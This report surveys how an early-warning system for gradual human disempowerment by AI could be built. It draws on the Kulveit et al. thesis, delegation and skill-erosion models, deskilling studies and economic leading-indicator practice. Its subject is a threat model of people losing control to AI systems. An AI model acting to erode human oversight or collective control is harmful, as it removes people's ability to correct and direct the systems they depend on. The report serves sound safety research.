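# Early warning of gradual human disempowerment: indicators, thresholds and triggers

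## What an early warning would have to detect

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose control of their societies to artificial intelligence without anyone seizing it. Companies, governments and individuals hand tasks and decisions to AI systems one at a time. Each handover makes sense to whoever makes it, but together they leave people with little say over their economy, state and culture. An early warning system would combine regular measurements with alarm levels and responses planned in advance, so that people could act in time. Work on one has barely begun. Flood forecasters, economists, climate scientists and ecologists have long experience with warnings in their own fields, and their successes and failures provide most of the available guidance.

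In this report, *delegation* means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person or institution used to handle. *Structural disempowerment* means the loss of people's collective influence over large social systems through many separate shifts, without anyone deliberately seizing power. Delegation is fairly easy to observe and often harmless. A warning system would have to detect whether it is adding up to structural disempowerment.

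### The gradual disempowerment thesis

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, the state and culture serve people tolerably well partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy. A less visible reason is that these systems have always depended on people. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and customs survive only if living people carry them on. A system that treated its people badly enough therefore damaged itself. As David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and co-author of the paper, said in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." AI that does the same work for less money removes that need, and with it a safeguard that nobody designed.

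In the economy, employers replace workers and later managers with AI, so people lose their wages and their say in what firms do. A state that draws its revenue and security from machines has less reason to keep its citizens educated, free or content. In culture, AI systems produce a growing share of what people read and watch, and ideas can spread without being good for the people who hold them. People could probably repair a loss in only one of these domains, since voters can tax an industry and citizens can publicly pressure a government. But Kulveit and colleagues expect the losses to reinforce one another, because economic power shapes politics and culture, and both shape the economy in turn. People would then lose influence in one domain while also losing the means to repair it from the others. This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, and it ends in a loss of influence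 that people cannot in practice undo.

Duvenaud's account contains an awkward detail for anyone who wants to measure this. He expects services to become cheaper and better, and he thinks politicians who lean on AI advisers may represent voters better in the short run. Incomes, prices and satisfaction with government could all improve while influence drains away, so welfare statistics would show nothing wrong. (He also puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 percent. That is a personal judgement; no model produces it.)

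Kulveit and colleagues ask for measurement in each domain, such as AI's share of economic output, the share of widely consumed content that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still follow it. They also call for research into early signs of lost influence and into the thresholds past which human influence would be critically compromised, but they name no such threshold. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" but leaves its location as a research question. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write that no widely accepted metrics exist even for the erosion of human agency itself. Duvenaud pointed to a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index as one attempt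 to supply such metrics.

### The vocabulary of warning

Economists who follow the business cycle sort their statistics by timing. A *leading indicator* moves before the change of interest. LibreTexts' *Leading Coincident and Lagging Economic Indicators* gives building permits as an example, because builders need them before they start work and construction usually turns before the rest of the economy does. A *coincident indicator*, such as the number of people on company payrolls, moves with the change. A *lagging indicator*, such as the average length of unemployment, moves after it. These labels summarise past behaviour and don't guarantee future timing. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators*, a US recession ended in November 2001, but payrolls did not reach their low until August 2003, even though they are classed as a coincident indicator.

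Flood warnings in a river town illustrate the other terms. The *threshold* is the value at which someone raises the alarm, say a river level of four metres. It becomes a *trigger* when a specified response is tied to it, such as the council clearing the riverside streets at four metres. *Lead time* is the time between the warning and the point after which a response no longer works, here the hours before water covers the only road out. It is a *false alarm* if the council clears the streets and the river stays within its banks, and a *miss* if the river floods the town without a warning.

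Careful forecasters sometimes raise false alarms. In *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in November*, the Conference Board forecast a short US recession in the first half of 2024 from its November 2023 index of leading indicators, but the economy kept growing.

### What a useful warning must do

In the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) definition of an *early warning system*, the purpose of monitoring and forecasting is to enable timely action before the event. A warning of disempowerment therefore has to come before the point of no return, leave time for a response, and distinguish dangerous change from harmless change. Someone also has to act on it.

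The point of no return may pass without any visible event. A commenter on the forum post *disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism* compares it to a bank failure, which is slow and then sudden, and adds that nobody can tell whether an organisation can still do something until it tries. An early warning therefore has to detect the loss of people's ability to take back control, rather than low influence at a given moment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) emphasises whether people keep practical options for contesting or replacing the systems they depend on. A ministry that delegates nearly all its work but could take it back next month is in less danger than one that delegates half and has dismissed everyone who knew how to do it.

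A warning must also come early enough for the response to be in place before the point of no return. If the response is a law that takes two years to pass, a warning six months before that point comes too late to help, even if it is correct.

Separating dangerous from harmless change is probably the hardest of the four. Albania has appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister. Diella began as a chatbot for online public services, and the hope is that it will reduce corruption by gradually taking over public procurement. This could be a step towards disempowerment or could give Albanians a state that serves them better. One of the thesis's co-authors, who collects such cases in the *gradual disempowerment monthly roundup*, predicts that people will quickly get used to them and that many small shifts will hide the size of the overall change.

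Counting AI use does not help much in detecting disempowerment. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that AI could write everyone's code without programmers losing anything that matters. The post suggests testing instead whether human overseers are rubber-stamping, by slipping in some cases they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. Influence over a ministry or a market has no physical signature like the one arms inspectors used to tell similar missiles apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and that inspectors distinguished them by their neutron signatures.

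The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) holds that a warning system is effective only when people act on it. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a paper on warnings of tipping events, adds that a skilful signal needs a decision-maker who can either adapt to the damage or intervene to prevent some of it. The paper also cites evidence that people cooperate less when they are unsure where a threshold lies. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a similar problem with slow political threats, where uncertainty over whether a government is really undermining democracy divides the people who would defend it and can demobilise voters. An unknown threshold thus makes the warning harder to time and people slower to respond.

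### An event with no past cases

All of this would be easier with a record to test against. *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time*, from the Barcelona School of Economics, describes a model that uses news coverage to detect coups and other institutional disruptions. The researchers trained it on data from 1989 to 2014 and tested it on later years up to October 2025. Because they had a record of real events, they could count how many the model caught and how many false alarms it gave.

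Nobody can test an early warning of structural disempowerment by AI against past events, because no such disempowerment has ever happened. There are no misses to count, and no way to tell whether an alarm was false or just early. Evidence has to come from models, partial cases and other fields, and each of these sources has an obvious weakness.

Moon and Boudreaux model collective decisions in terms of decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a choice if their members agree. They propose tracking how these coalitions are distributed, how small the smallest ones have become, and who belongs to them. In their model, erosion ends when a single minimal coalition decides everything. The model is useful for identifying what to count, but observers cannot use it to determine how close a real country has come to that endpoint or how fast the final stage of erosion would be.

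Partial cases of disempowerment exist, but they are small. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's actual use of AI models and distinguishes this from the more permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It also connects the two, arguing that many individual losses become an economic one if teams of people and AI produce work that departs from human values and still outcompete teams of people alone. Norway is a different kind of partial case, because the state has an enormous source of income other than its citizens' work. Oil money funds about a quarter of government spending there, and a bestselling book argues that the wealth is degrading Norwegian society, with symptoms that include slow productivity growth and high rates of sick leave. The co-author who reports this in the monthly roundup declines to draw a firm lesson from it, which seems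 right, since Norway is still a democracy.

Early-warning methods have track records in finance, climate science and ecology, but not in AI. Applying them to AI requires an argument that a society delegating to AI behaves, in the relevant respects, like a banking system or a lake. Researchers can directly test only single links in the chain, such as whether rubber-stamping in an office predicts that its staff can no longer do the work unaided. A post on *ai amplified democratic backsliding* objects that existing indices capture only threats that have already materialised, and recommends watching small early triggers instead, because this transition may be harder to reverse than earlier ones. The advice is sensible, but smaller and earlier signs are more weakly tied to the outcome.

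### Whether people would resist

What to watch for also depends on how events would unfold. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe how a loss in one domain deepens losses in others but leave out negative feedback, in which harm provokes a reaction that checks it. Their society therefore slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, which Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds implausible on historical grounds. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's screenwriters struck for rules on AI in 2023. The workers whom AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were. The European Union, China and the United States also already regulate AI in different ways, which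 makes a single worldwide decline less likely than several different paths. Jedlička also expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could alone set off a social rupture before the technology arrives, and calls this a "social singularity".

The machine-breakers' resistance is not enough to support the critique, because the machines stayed. Jedlička grants that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. But Duvenaud's own precedent doesn't fit a quiet loss of power well either. He compares humanity's prospects to those of kings who became figureheads, but England fought a civil war and beheaded Charles I before that happened.

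Duvenaud defends the thesis while expecting plenty of resistance. He thinks voters will back politicians who promise to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, but that these promises will fail because competition leaves governments without workable ways to slow automation. If 30 or 40 percent of the population has no work and ample time to protest, he expects states to restrict protest, since they could not survive it. Resistance has also drawn much of its force from the need for human labor, which AI removes. A strike hurts an employer who cannot replace the strikers, as in the 2023 screenwriters' strike, but workers whom AI has already replaced lack that leverage. Sahoo adds that formal channels for objection can make matters worse, because an institution that appears to listen gains the legitimacy to delegate more, even if objections almost never succeed.

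So the main question is whether resistance changes anything, and no one can settle that in advance. Jedlička concedes that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out with little notice.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) argues that much of the work on this risk can wait, because a gradual risk gives people time to understand it and respond as it emerges, with powerful AI to help them. This is a reasonable point about urgency, but it assumes that somebody notices the risk, which is what a warning system is for. Davidson also thinks that if AI systems do what their owners want, extreme concentration of power among a few people is more likely, because humans would still own the capital. The share of wealth in human hands could therefore stay near 100 percent while almost everyone lost influence, so an indicator based on it could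 miss the change.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, monitors should jointly track how far the economy, the state and culture still need people. They should not be reassured by public calm, since people without leverage may also be quiet. If Jedlička is right, monitors should also track how each country reacts, and expect jumps and reversals rather than a steady decline. To help compare the two views, they could count attempts by voters, unions, courts and legislatures to limit or reverse some use of AI, and record the share that succeed. A success rate that does not fall would favour Jedlička, whereas Kulveit and colleagues' thesis predicts many attempts and a falling success rate.

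Resistance would also make every other series harder to interpret. *From trends to optimized forecasts* reports that standard warning signals can fail in systems under several opposing pressures, and a society that is both delegating and resisting delegation is such a system. The warning itself adds another pressure. If it leads people to act in time, no disaster follows, and the records look the same as they would after a false alarm.

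## Deciding which handovers to AI could not be reversed

Some handovers are easy to undo. A company that dislikes its AI scheduling tool can cancel the subscription and draw up the rota by hand again, provided somebody there still knows how. Other handovers may show *hysteresis*, which means that undoing the cause does not undo the effect. For example, if a ball lies in one of two hollows, a hard enough push sends it over the ridge into the other, and it stays there after the pushing stops. Each hollow is a stable state, because a ball nudged slightly rolls back to the bottom, and the ridge between them is the tipping point.

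*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) simulates a population whose members work alone or with AI and tend to copy peers who earn more. Their skills grow with practice and fade with reliance on AI. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, a population of experts switches to AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. But once everyone relies on AI, they go back only if its value drops below about 0.32, because anyone who tries working alone starts with almost no skill and earns little until it returns. Between those values, the population stays as it was. A period of cheap AI could therefore leave a profession dependent on it even after prices rise. The return point depends on how fast people relearn and hardly at all on how fast they forget. Doubling the speed of relearning in the simulation raises the return point to 0.49.

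People can have little influence today without being stuck in dependence, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* measures the two separately. One quantity rates people's current effective influence from 0 to 1. The other is the probability that they will keep or regain meaningful influence, given that a specified hazardous process is under way. The paper also points out that failure to recover by a certain date does not prove that a loss is permanent. Anyone who calls it permanent has to explain why no realistic route to recovery remains.

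### Skill and reliance in a feedback loop

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, offer one such explanation. They model a person who faces a long series of similar tasks and delegates some of them to AI. The person's skill is θ and the share of tasks they delegate is *p*, both between 0 and 1. These change over time as follows:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \theta(1-\theta)\left[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta p\,\theta\right]$$

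$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\, p(1-p)\left[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\right]$$

In the first equation, (1−p)(1−θ) is what the person learns from the tasks they still do, and Δpθ is what they forget because of the tasks they delegate, with Δ setting the strength of that decay. In the second, θₐ is the AI's skill, and the squared terms measure how far the person and the AI each fall short of perfect work. Delegation rises when the AI does better than the person and falls when it does worse, at a speed that depends on κ. The factors in front of the square brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

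If a rule fixes the delegated share p, skill settles at (1−p)/(1−p+Δp), where Δ is the decay strength, regardless of where it started. With a decay strength of 2, someone who always delegates a fifth of their tasks ends up with a skill of 0.67, and someone who always delegates half ends up at 0.33. This loss is reversible, because lowering the share brings skill back up.

When people instead adjust their delegation to results, they can settle into either of two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation or no skill with full delegation. The boundary between these outcomes runs through a saddle point, an equilibrium that a small disturbance can upset. At the saddle point, the person's skill equals the AI's and delegation equals (1−θₐ)/(1−(1−Δ)θₐ). For an AI skill (θₐ) of 0.5 and a decay strength (Δ) of 2, this is 0.33. Suppose two people both start with a skill of 0.5. One starts by delegating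 30 percent of tasks, practises enough to overtake the AI, and gradually stops using it. The other starts by delegating 40 percent, forgets faster than they learn, falls behind the AI and so delegates more, until they have no skill left.

Better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely. If the AI's skill is 0.6, the saddle moves to a skill of 0.6 and a delegation of 0.25, and the person who started at 30 percent now loses their skill too. A more capable AI outperforms people over a wider range of skill, so reliance keeps growing among people who would have outgrown a weaker AI. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in general, the share a person of given skill can delegate without sliding towards the low-skill outcome never rises as AI improves.

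Performance figures would not reveal the decline in skill. If someone with a skill of 0.4 delegates 40 percent of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5, their average loss (the squared shortfall from perfect work) starts at 0.32, compared with 0.36 if they worked alone. They end with no skill and a loss of 0.25, because the AI now does everything. Their output has improved, so the damage appears only in comparison with what they could have achieved through practice, which in this model is perfect work. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the advantage of delegating always runs out for people who start below the AI's level, but in their simulations a better AI can delay that point for a long time.

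The model is meant as a qualitative guide and has not been calibrated to real people. When people in the model can learn from the AI's answers, the low-skill outcome persists, but at a level above zero skill. In the model, skill recovers from any level above zero if someone takes the AI away completely. People stay in the low-skill state because they have no reason to practise while the AI does better work, so an outside authority that made them practise could get them out.

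### A proposed threshold for AI capability

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to estimate how good AI must be before human capability collapses. They write *H* for human capability, *D* for the delegated share and *K* for the AI's capability relative to a human expert's:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta HD$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma(K-H)D(1-D) + \delta D^2(1-D)$$

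Here α is the speed of learning, β the speed of forgetting, γ people's sensitivity to the AI's advantage, and δ the pressure to do what others do. The main difference from Huang and Vishnoi's account is social pressure, which can push people to delegate even when the AI is no better than they are. Learning also depends on existing capability, so people who have lost nearly all of it relearn extremely slowly. The small number ε, normally 0.01, is people's capacity to learn from scratch.

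To find the threshold, Park and colleagues simulated 100 agents who followed these rules with some random variation. Average capability stayed above 0.80 as long as *K* was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at a *K* of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They place the threshold near 0.85, where the curve is steepest. The equations alone don't produce this sudden drop, because full capability remains a stable state for every *K* below 1. In the simulation, random fluctuations push agents across the boundary even when *K* is below 1, so the threshold should depend on the size of those fluctuations. Other parameter values put it between 0.82 and 0.92.

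The evidence behind the numbers is thin. Park and colleagues estimated forgetting rates in education, medicine, navigation and aviation, each from a single observation. For instance, they converted a 21 percent decline over 12 weeks to a rate of 0.02 per week, so a model run at that rate for 12 weeks has to produce a decline of about 21 percent. They acknowledge that such a fit has "zero degrees of freedom", meaning it could not have failed to match the data. For aviation, they treat the failure of 38 percent of pilots on a task as a 38 percent loss of capability.

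Park and colleagues also fitted the model to mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international school test, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, it reproduces the 102 scores closely (R² = 0.946). But they used the rate of internet adoption as the delegated share, and using the internet is very different from having a machine do one's algebra. The data also end before pupils had capable chatbots, and the researchers acknowledge that the data cannot establish a cause. A good fit to a gradual decline also cannot confirm the model's predicted sharp drop, because none of the countries has reached that point.

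Park and colleagues' own ranking of AI models raises a further problem. They average each model's scores, relative to human experts, on tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, averages 0.86, and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, averages 0.96. If the threshold is right, AI crossed it three years before the paper appeared. It could still be right, because it concerns the level at which capability eventually settles, and the fall could take many years. But then it can't be used to estimate how much time is left. Critics also dispute GPT-4's result on the bar exam, and the lower estimate reduces its average to 0.83, just below the threshold. Because one exam score can change whether a model crosses it, the threshold is not ready for use as a warning, and Park and colleagues themselves call it a hypothesis derived from their mathematical model.

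The same caution applies to the proposed remedy. In the simulation, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI preserves "92% more capability" than having no such rule. But capability is only 0.31 with the rule, compared with 0.16 without it, which is still less than a third of the maximum.

### What happened when people worked without the AI

Two of the four forgetting rates come from the best-known studies of AI and skill. The medical rate comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4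 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study did not test recovery, because the software was still in use on other days. Park and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe the decline as what happens "when the AI is removed". The study also compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published criticisms: the patients differed between the periods, nobody recorded how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and detection of the more dangerous growths did not significantly decline. The number of colonoscopies also nearly doubled, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Even with the software running, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3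 percent of cases, below their earlier unaided rate. Lost skill, a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could each explain part of that. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when the AI is actually withdrawn. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of similar software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before, 26.7 percent during and 27.2 percent after. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9 percent before, 39.5 percent during and 36.3 percent after, and the difference between before and after was not significant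 once adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary and fade when the AI is withdrawn. However, the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss, and its doctors had used the software for only months.

The education figure comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned about fifty classes at a Turkish high school to different conditions for four 90-minute mathematics sessions, as described in PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Pupils with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems than pupils without one, but after losing access they did 17 percent worse than those who had never had it. A version with safeguards for learning raised practice results by 127 percent and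 largely avoided the later harm. Park and colleagues convert the 17 percent into a rate of forgetting. But the experiment compared pupils with a control group while all of them were learning, so the gap may consist of things the chatbot users never learned. A society can also lose a skill this way, when its next generation fails to acquire it, but the remedy then is to teach those pupils a skill they may never have had.

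Other experiments have had mixed results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, in which participants did worse and gave up more often after the AI was taken away. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) notes that this followed only about ten minutes of assistance, and that a loss of motivation could partly explain the immediate drop. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), by contrast, participants kept some of the gains they had made with AI, and the study found no harm immediately after it was withdrawn.

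Longer follow-ups are rare, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes two with conflicting results. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Barcaui found that chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days than students who studied conventionally. How people use the AI seems to matter a good deal. In the trials by Liu and by Contractor and Reyes, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who asked for finished answers, but they chose how to use the AI, so they may have been more motivated to begin with.

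None of these studies found a skill that people could not regain, but none lasted long enough to rule out permanent loss. The case for irreversible loss in individuals therefore depends on the models. The case is stronger for institutions, because an institution can lose a capability even if no individual forgets anything.

### From lost skills to locked-in institutions

A tax office that replaces its auditors with AI may lose them to other jobs within a year. The auditors keep their skills, but the office can no longer audit without the AI and has nobody to train new staff. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models this effect. In the model, an organisation rebuilds capability faster the more of it remains, because rebuilding needs mentors, routines and institutional memory. If capability falls below a certain level, it does not recover, even if the organisation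 stops using AI.

That level depends on how far the organisation cuts its AI use. With the illustrative settings in Battu's paper, ending AI use restores capability as long as about 5 percent of it survives, but cutting AI use to half its maximum restores it only if about 29 percent survives. Nobody has measured these values in a real organisation, and *When AI performs, what remains?* cautions that researchers have mostly inferred organisational effects from studies of individuals. Still, the comparison suggests that a partial withdrawal may fail where a complete one would succeed. Battu also stresses that AI which prompts people to investigate for themselves could strengthen capability, so the outcome does not depend only on the amount of AI use.

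Reversal depends on records as well as staff. If the tax office's case files exist only in the supplier's system, or the reasons for past decisions are recorded only in a model's outputs, new auditors have little to learn from. The contract may also impose a notice period, an exit fee or restrictions on moving the data. An office can stop using software on its own authority, but if parliament has made the software's assessments legally binding, or abolished the right to a human decision, only parliament can restore the old arrangement.

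People who benefit from the handover may also oppose a return to slower, more expensive work, even if they act in good faith. The supplier wants to keep its revenue, the finance ministry has already spent the savings, and honest taxpayers may like getting their refunds in a day. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how this can lead to people keeping formal authority over a system while losing any effective influence over it. The tax office could still have the legal right to switch off its AI but be unable to exercise that right.

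Australia has taken an automated function back, at great expense. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, its welfare authorities calculated supposed overpayments by averaging people's annual income across the fortnights in which they had received benefits, and claimed the money back. The software did simple data-matching and was not AI, but it replaced checks that officials had made, such as asking employers for payslips. People with irregular earnings received bills for money they did not owe, and in 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". In November 2019, facing a court challenge, the government stopped raising debts on the basis of averaging alone. In 2020 it undertook to repay 721 million Australian dollars on about 470,000 debts, and it later agreed to pay a further 112 million in compensation.

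Most of that money paid for harm already done, so it is a poor guide to the cost of restoring human checks. The case is more useful for showing how legal authority affects reversal. Parliament had never authorised averaging, so claimants could challenge it in court under existing law. If parliament had legalised it first, claimants would have needed a new parliamentary majority to reverse it.

### Grading a handover

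An organisation can grade how reversible a handover would be before making it, by estimating how long reversal would take, what it would cost and who would have to agree. The boundaries between grades in the following table are matters of judgement, and a hospital would draw them differently from a parking authority.

| Grade | Time to restore adequate human work | Cost | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
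| Easily reversible | Weeks, with present staff | Fits the existing budget | The manager who delegated the task |
| Reversible with effort | Months to two years, with hiring and training | Needs new money | A board, a minister or a court |
| Practically irreversible | Longer than any likely warning would allow, or nobody remains to teach the work | More than any likely sponsor would pay | A legislature, or a supplier or foreign government that can refuse |

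The worst of the three entries should decide the grade. A task that staff could resume tomorrow at no cost is still practically irreversible if the change needs the consent of someone who will never give it. To fill in the table, the organisation needs answers to some specific questions:

- Who could do this work next month without the AI, and when did they last do it?
- Who would train their replacements, and does the organisation own the records and manuals they would need?
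- What notice, fees and limits on moving data does the contract impose?
- Which laws, budgets and other automated systems now depend on the AI?
- Who gains from the arrangement, and can any of them block its reversal?

The answers go out of date as staff leave and contracts renew, so a grade needs regular review. On the Norwegian evidence, polyp-detection software belongs in the top row, because doctors who had used it for some months showed no measurable loss when they went back to working without it. The same software could belong in the bottom row after twenty years if every new doctor had trained with it and all the doctors who trained without it had retired.

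## Choosing indicators that move before the harm

An early-warning indicator has to change before the harm occurs. If a tax office notices a problem only when it has no auditors left, it may be too late to hire them back. Tracing the causal chain that leads to the harm helps to find earlier signs. Suppose an AI system becomes able to select and carry out tax audits. Tax offices adopt it, and the auditors who are supposed to check its work start approving nearly everything. The offices then cut staff, and the remaining auditors' skills fade. Auditors and taxpayers lose their bargaining power over how the system works, and eventually the audits match what people want less and less.

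An indicator leads or lags only relative to some event. In the following table, that event is the moment when the handover becomes practically irreversible.

| Link in the chain | Observable | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes able to do the work | Share of past audits on which it matches experienced auditors | Leads |
| Offices adopt it | Share of audits that AI carries out | Leads |
| Human review becomes nominal | Share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch | Leads, by less |
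| Staff and skills shrink | Number of auditors who have completed a case without AI in the past year | Roughly coincides |
| People lose bargaining power | Share of challenges to the system that staff or taxpayers win | Lags |
| Outcomes drift | Gap between what taxpayers want audited and what the office audits | Lags |

These timings follow from the order of the chain, and nobody has tested them. The order can also change. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. Young people might stop training as auditors before any office buys the software, so enrolment could fall before adoption rises.

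Several of the economy-wide measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose also fit on the chain. The fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make belongs with adoption, the amount of money they spend without supervision with review, and labour's share of national income with bargaining power. Labour's share has stayed at around 60 percent in the United States for over a century, so a lasting fall would be easy to notice, but it would probably come late.

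### More time or more certainty

In any chain whose links sometimes fail, early links give more warning time but predict the final outcome less reliably. Suppose, for illustration, that each link leads to the next 70 percent of the time and each step takes two years. An alarm at the first link would give ten years' warning, but outcomes would go on to drift only 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵). An alarm when staff and skills shrink would be right 49 percent of the time and give four years' warning. But those four years might be useless, because the offices may already have passed the point of no return.

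Adoption is especially hard to interpret because it can also strengthen people. A legal aid centre that uses AI to draft appeals may help far more taxpayers challenge the office. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between AI that augments people and AI that displaces their influence as an open research question, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also cautions that dependence need not produce disempowerment. Rising adoption is therefore a reason to look more closely at the next link, where planted errors test the reviewers. If reviewers still catch most of the errors, the office has adopted AI without giving up control. If they catch few, the office may still have enough skilled staff to improve its reviews.

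How quickly institutions would lose capacity is very uncertain. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* assumes a loss of 8 percent a year, based partly on research on outsourcing. At that rate, institutions would lose half their capacity in about eight years. But the paper also cites a study that measured skill losses of 10 to 15 percent a month among people who relied on AI, which would halve their skill in four to seven months. An annual staff survey would be frequent enough to track the slower decline but nearly useless for the faster one.

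### Testing whether an indicator leads

Economists have the longest experience of testing whether an indicator moves before the event it is meant to predict. In 1937 a steep recession interrupted the US recovery from the Great Depression. Treasury secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, which statistics would best show when the recession would end. The resulting study, *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals* (Mitchell and Burns, 1938), compared 487 data series with past recoveries and kept 71. An ideal indicator, it said, would cover at least half a century, always lead by the same interval, move smoothly and strongly, and have a clear connection to general business activity. None of the series met all these conditions.

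Testing an indicator starts with dating the event it is meant to predict, as Mitchell and Burns did for economic recoveries. A recovery has no single starting moment, because production, prices and employment turn at different times over a year or more. They dated each recovery to the month around which the upturns clustered, using the trade press of the time as well as statistics. For the tax office, the event could be its first failure in a drill that requires it to work for a month without AI. Without a dated event, nobody can tell whether a rising series gives early warning. *Who's in Charge?*, for example, found that signs of users adopting distorted beliefs in conversations with AI became markedly more common from June 2025. This may be an early sign of something larger, but there is no later event to compare it with.

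The tester then dates the turning points in the indicator and measures how long before or after the event they occur. The tester needs to settle the dating rules beforehand, because the rules alone can make an indicator appear to lead. When business activity had two peaks or two troughs close together, Mitchell and Burns usually took the later one, and they acknowledged that this biased their results towards leads.

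The test must also use only the data that people had at the time. Michaillat (2025), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, gives the example of the 2001 recession, of which the GDP figures published in January 2002 gave no clear sign. By the end of that year, the revised figures showed three successive quarters of decline. Revisions could easily mislead someone tracking whether the economy still needs workers. According to Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026), the latest annual revision lowered US industrial production by about 1.4 percentage points relative to January 2025, which narrowed the gap between production and employment. But statisticians also raised estimated annualised GDP growth for the third quarter of 2026 to 4.2 percent, so the gap between total output and the labour market remained.

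Finally, an indicator has to work on cases that weren't used to choose it. Michaillat combined US unemployment and job vacancy figures in 95,832 different ways, and 1,028 of the resulting indicators identified every recession from 1929 to 2025 without a false alarm. With so many candidates, some will fit the past by luck, so Michaillat repeatedly chose indicators using data up to a certain date and scored them on the next episode. Choosing the ones with the earliest first warnings gave the worst results, which is a reason for caution about choosing indicators of disempowerment for their long lead. In a simulation of the years since 1978, even the full procedure gave its first warnings an average of about a month after recessions had begun. It also wrongly signalled a recession during the labour market slowdown of 2023 and 2024.

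There are no past cases of whole societies to use for this last test, but individual offices and hospitals can lose the ability to work without AI, and drills would show when they have. Researchers could choose indicators using one group of these organizations and test them on another group.

### The record of leading indicators

Early results in economics were encouraging. Moore (1983), in *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators*, tested a 1950 list of indicators, based on data up to 1938, against the business cycles of 1948 to 1975. The leading indicators turned before downturns in 89 percent of comparisons, up from 80 percent in the earlier period, and before recoveries in 71 percent, down from 81 percent. However, their average lead before downturns varied between 6 and 21 months, so they were a poor guide to how much time was left. An index built from the list also fell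 three times without a recession.

Some indicators stopped working because the economy changed. Inner tube production was a useful indicator, because it responded to car sales and tyre repairs, until manufacturers introduced the tubeless tyre. Other assessments of leading indexes are harsher than Moore's. Haver Analytics' *Composite Index Of Leading Indicators* (2023) cites studies in which nearly half of the indexes' downturn signals were false.

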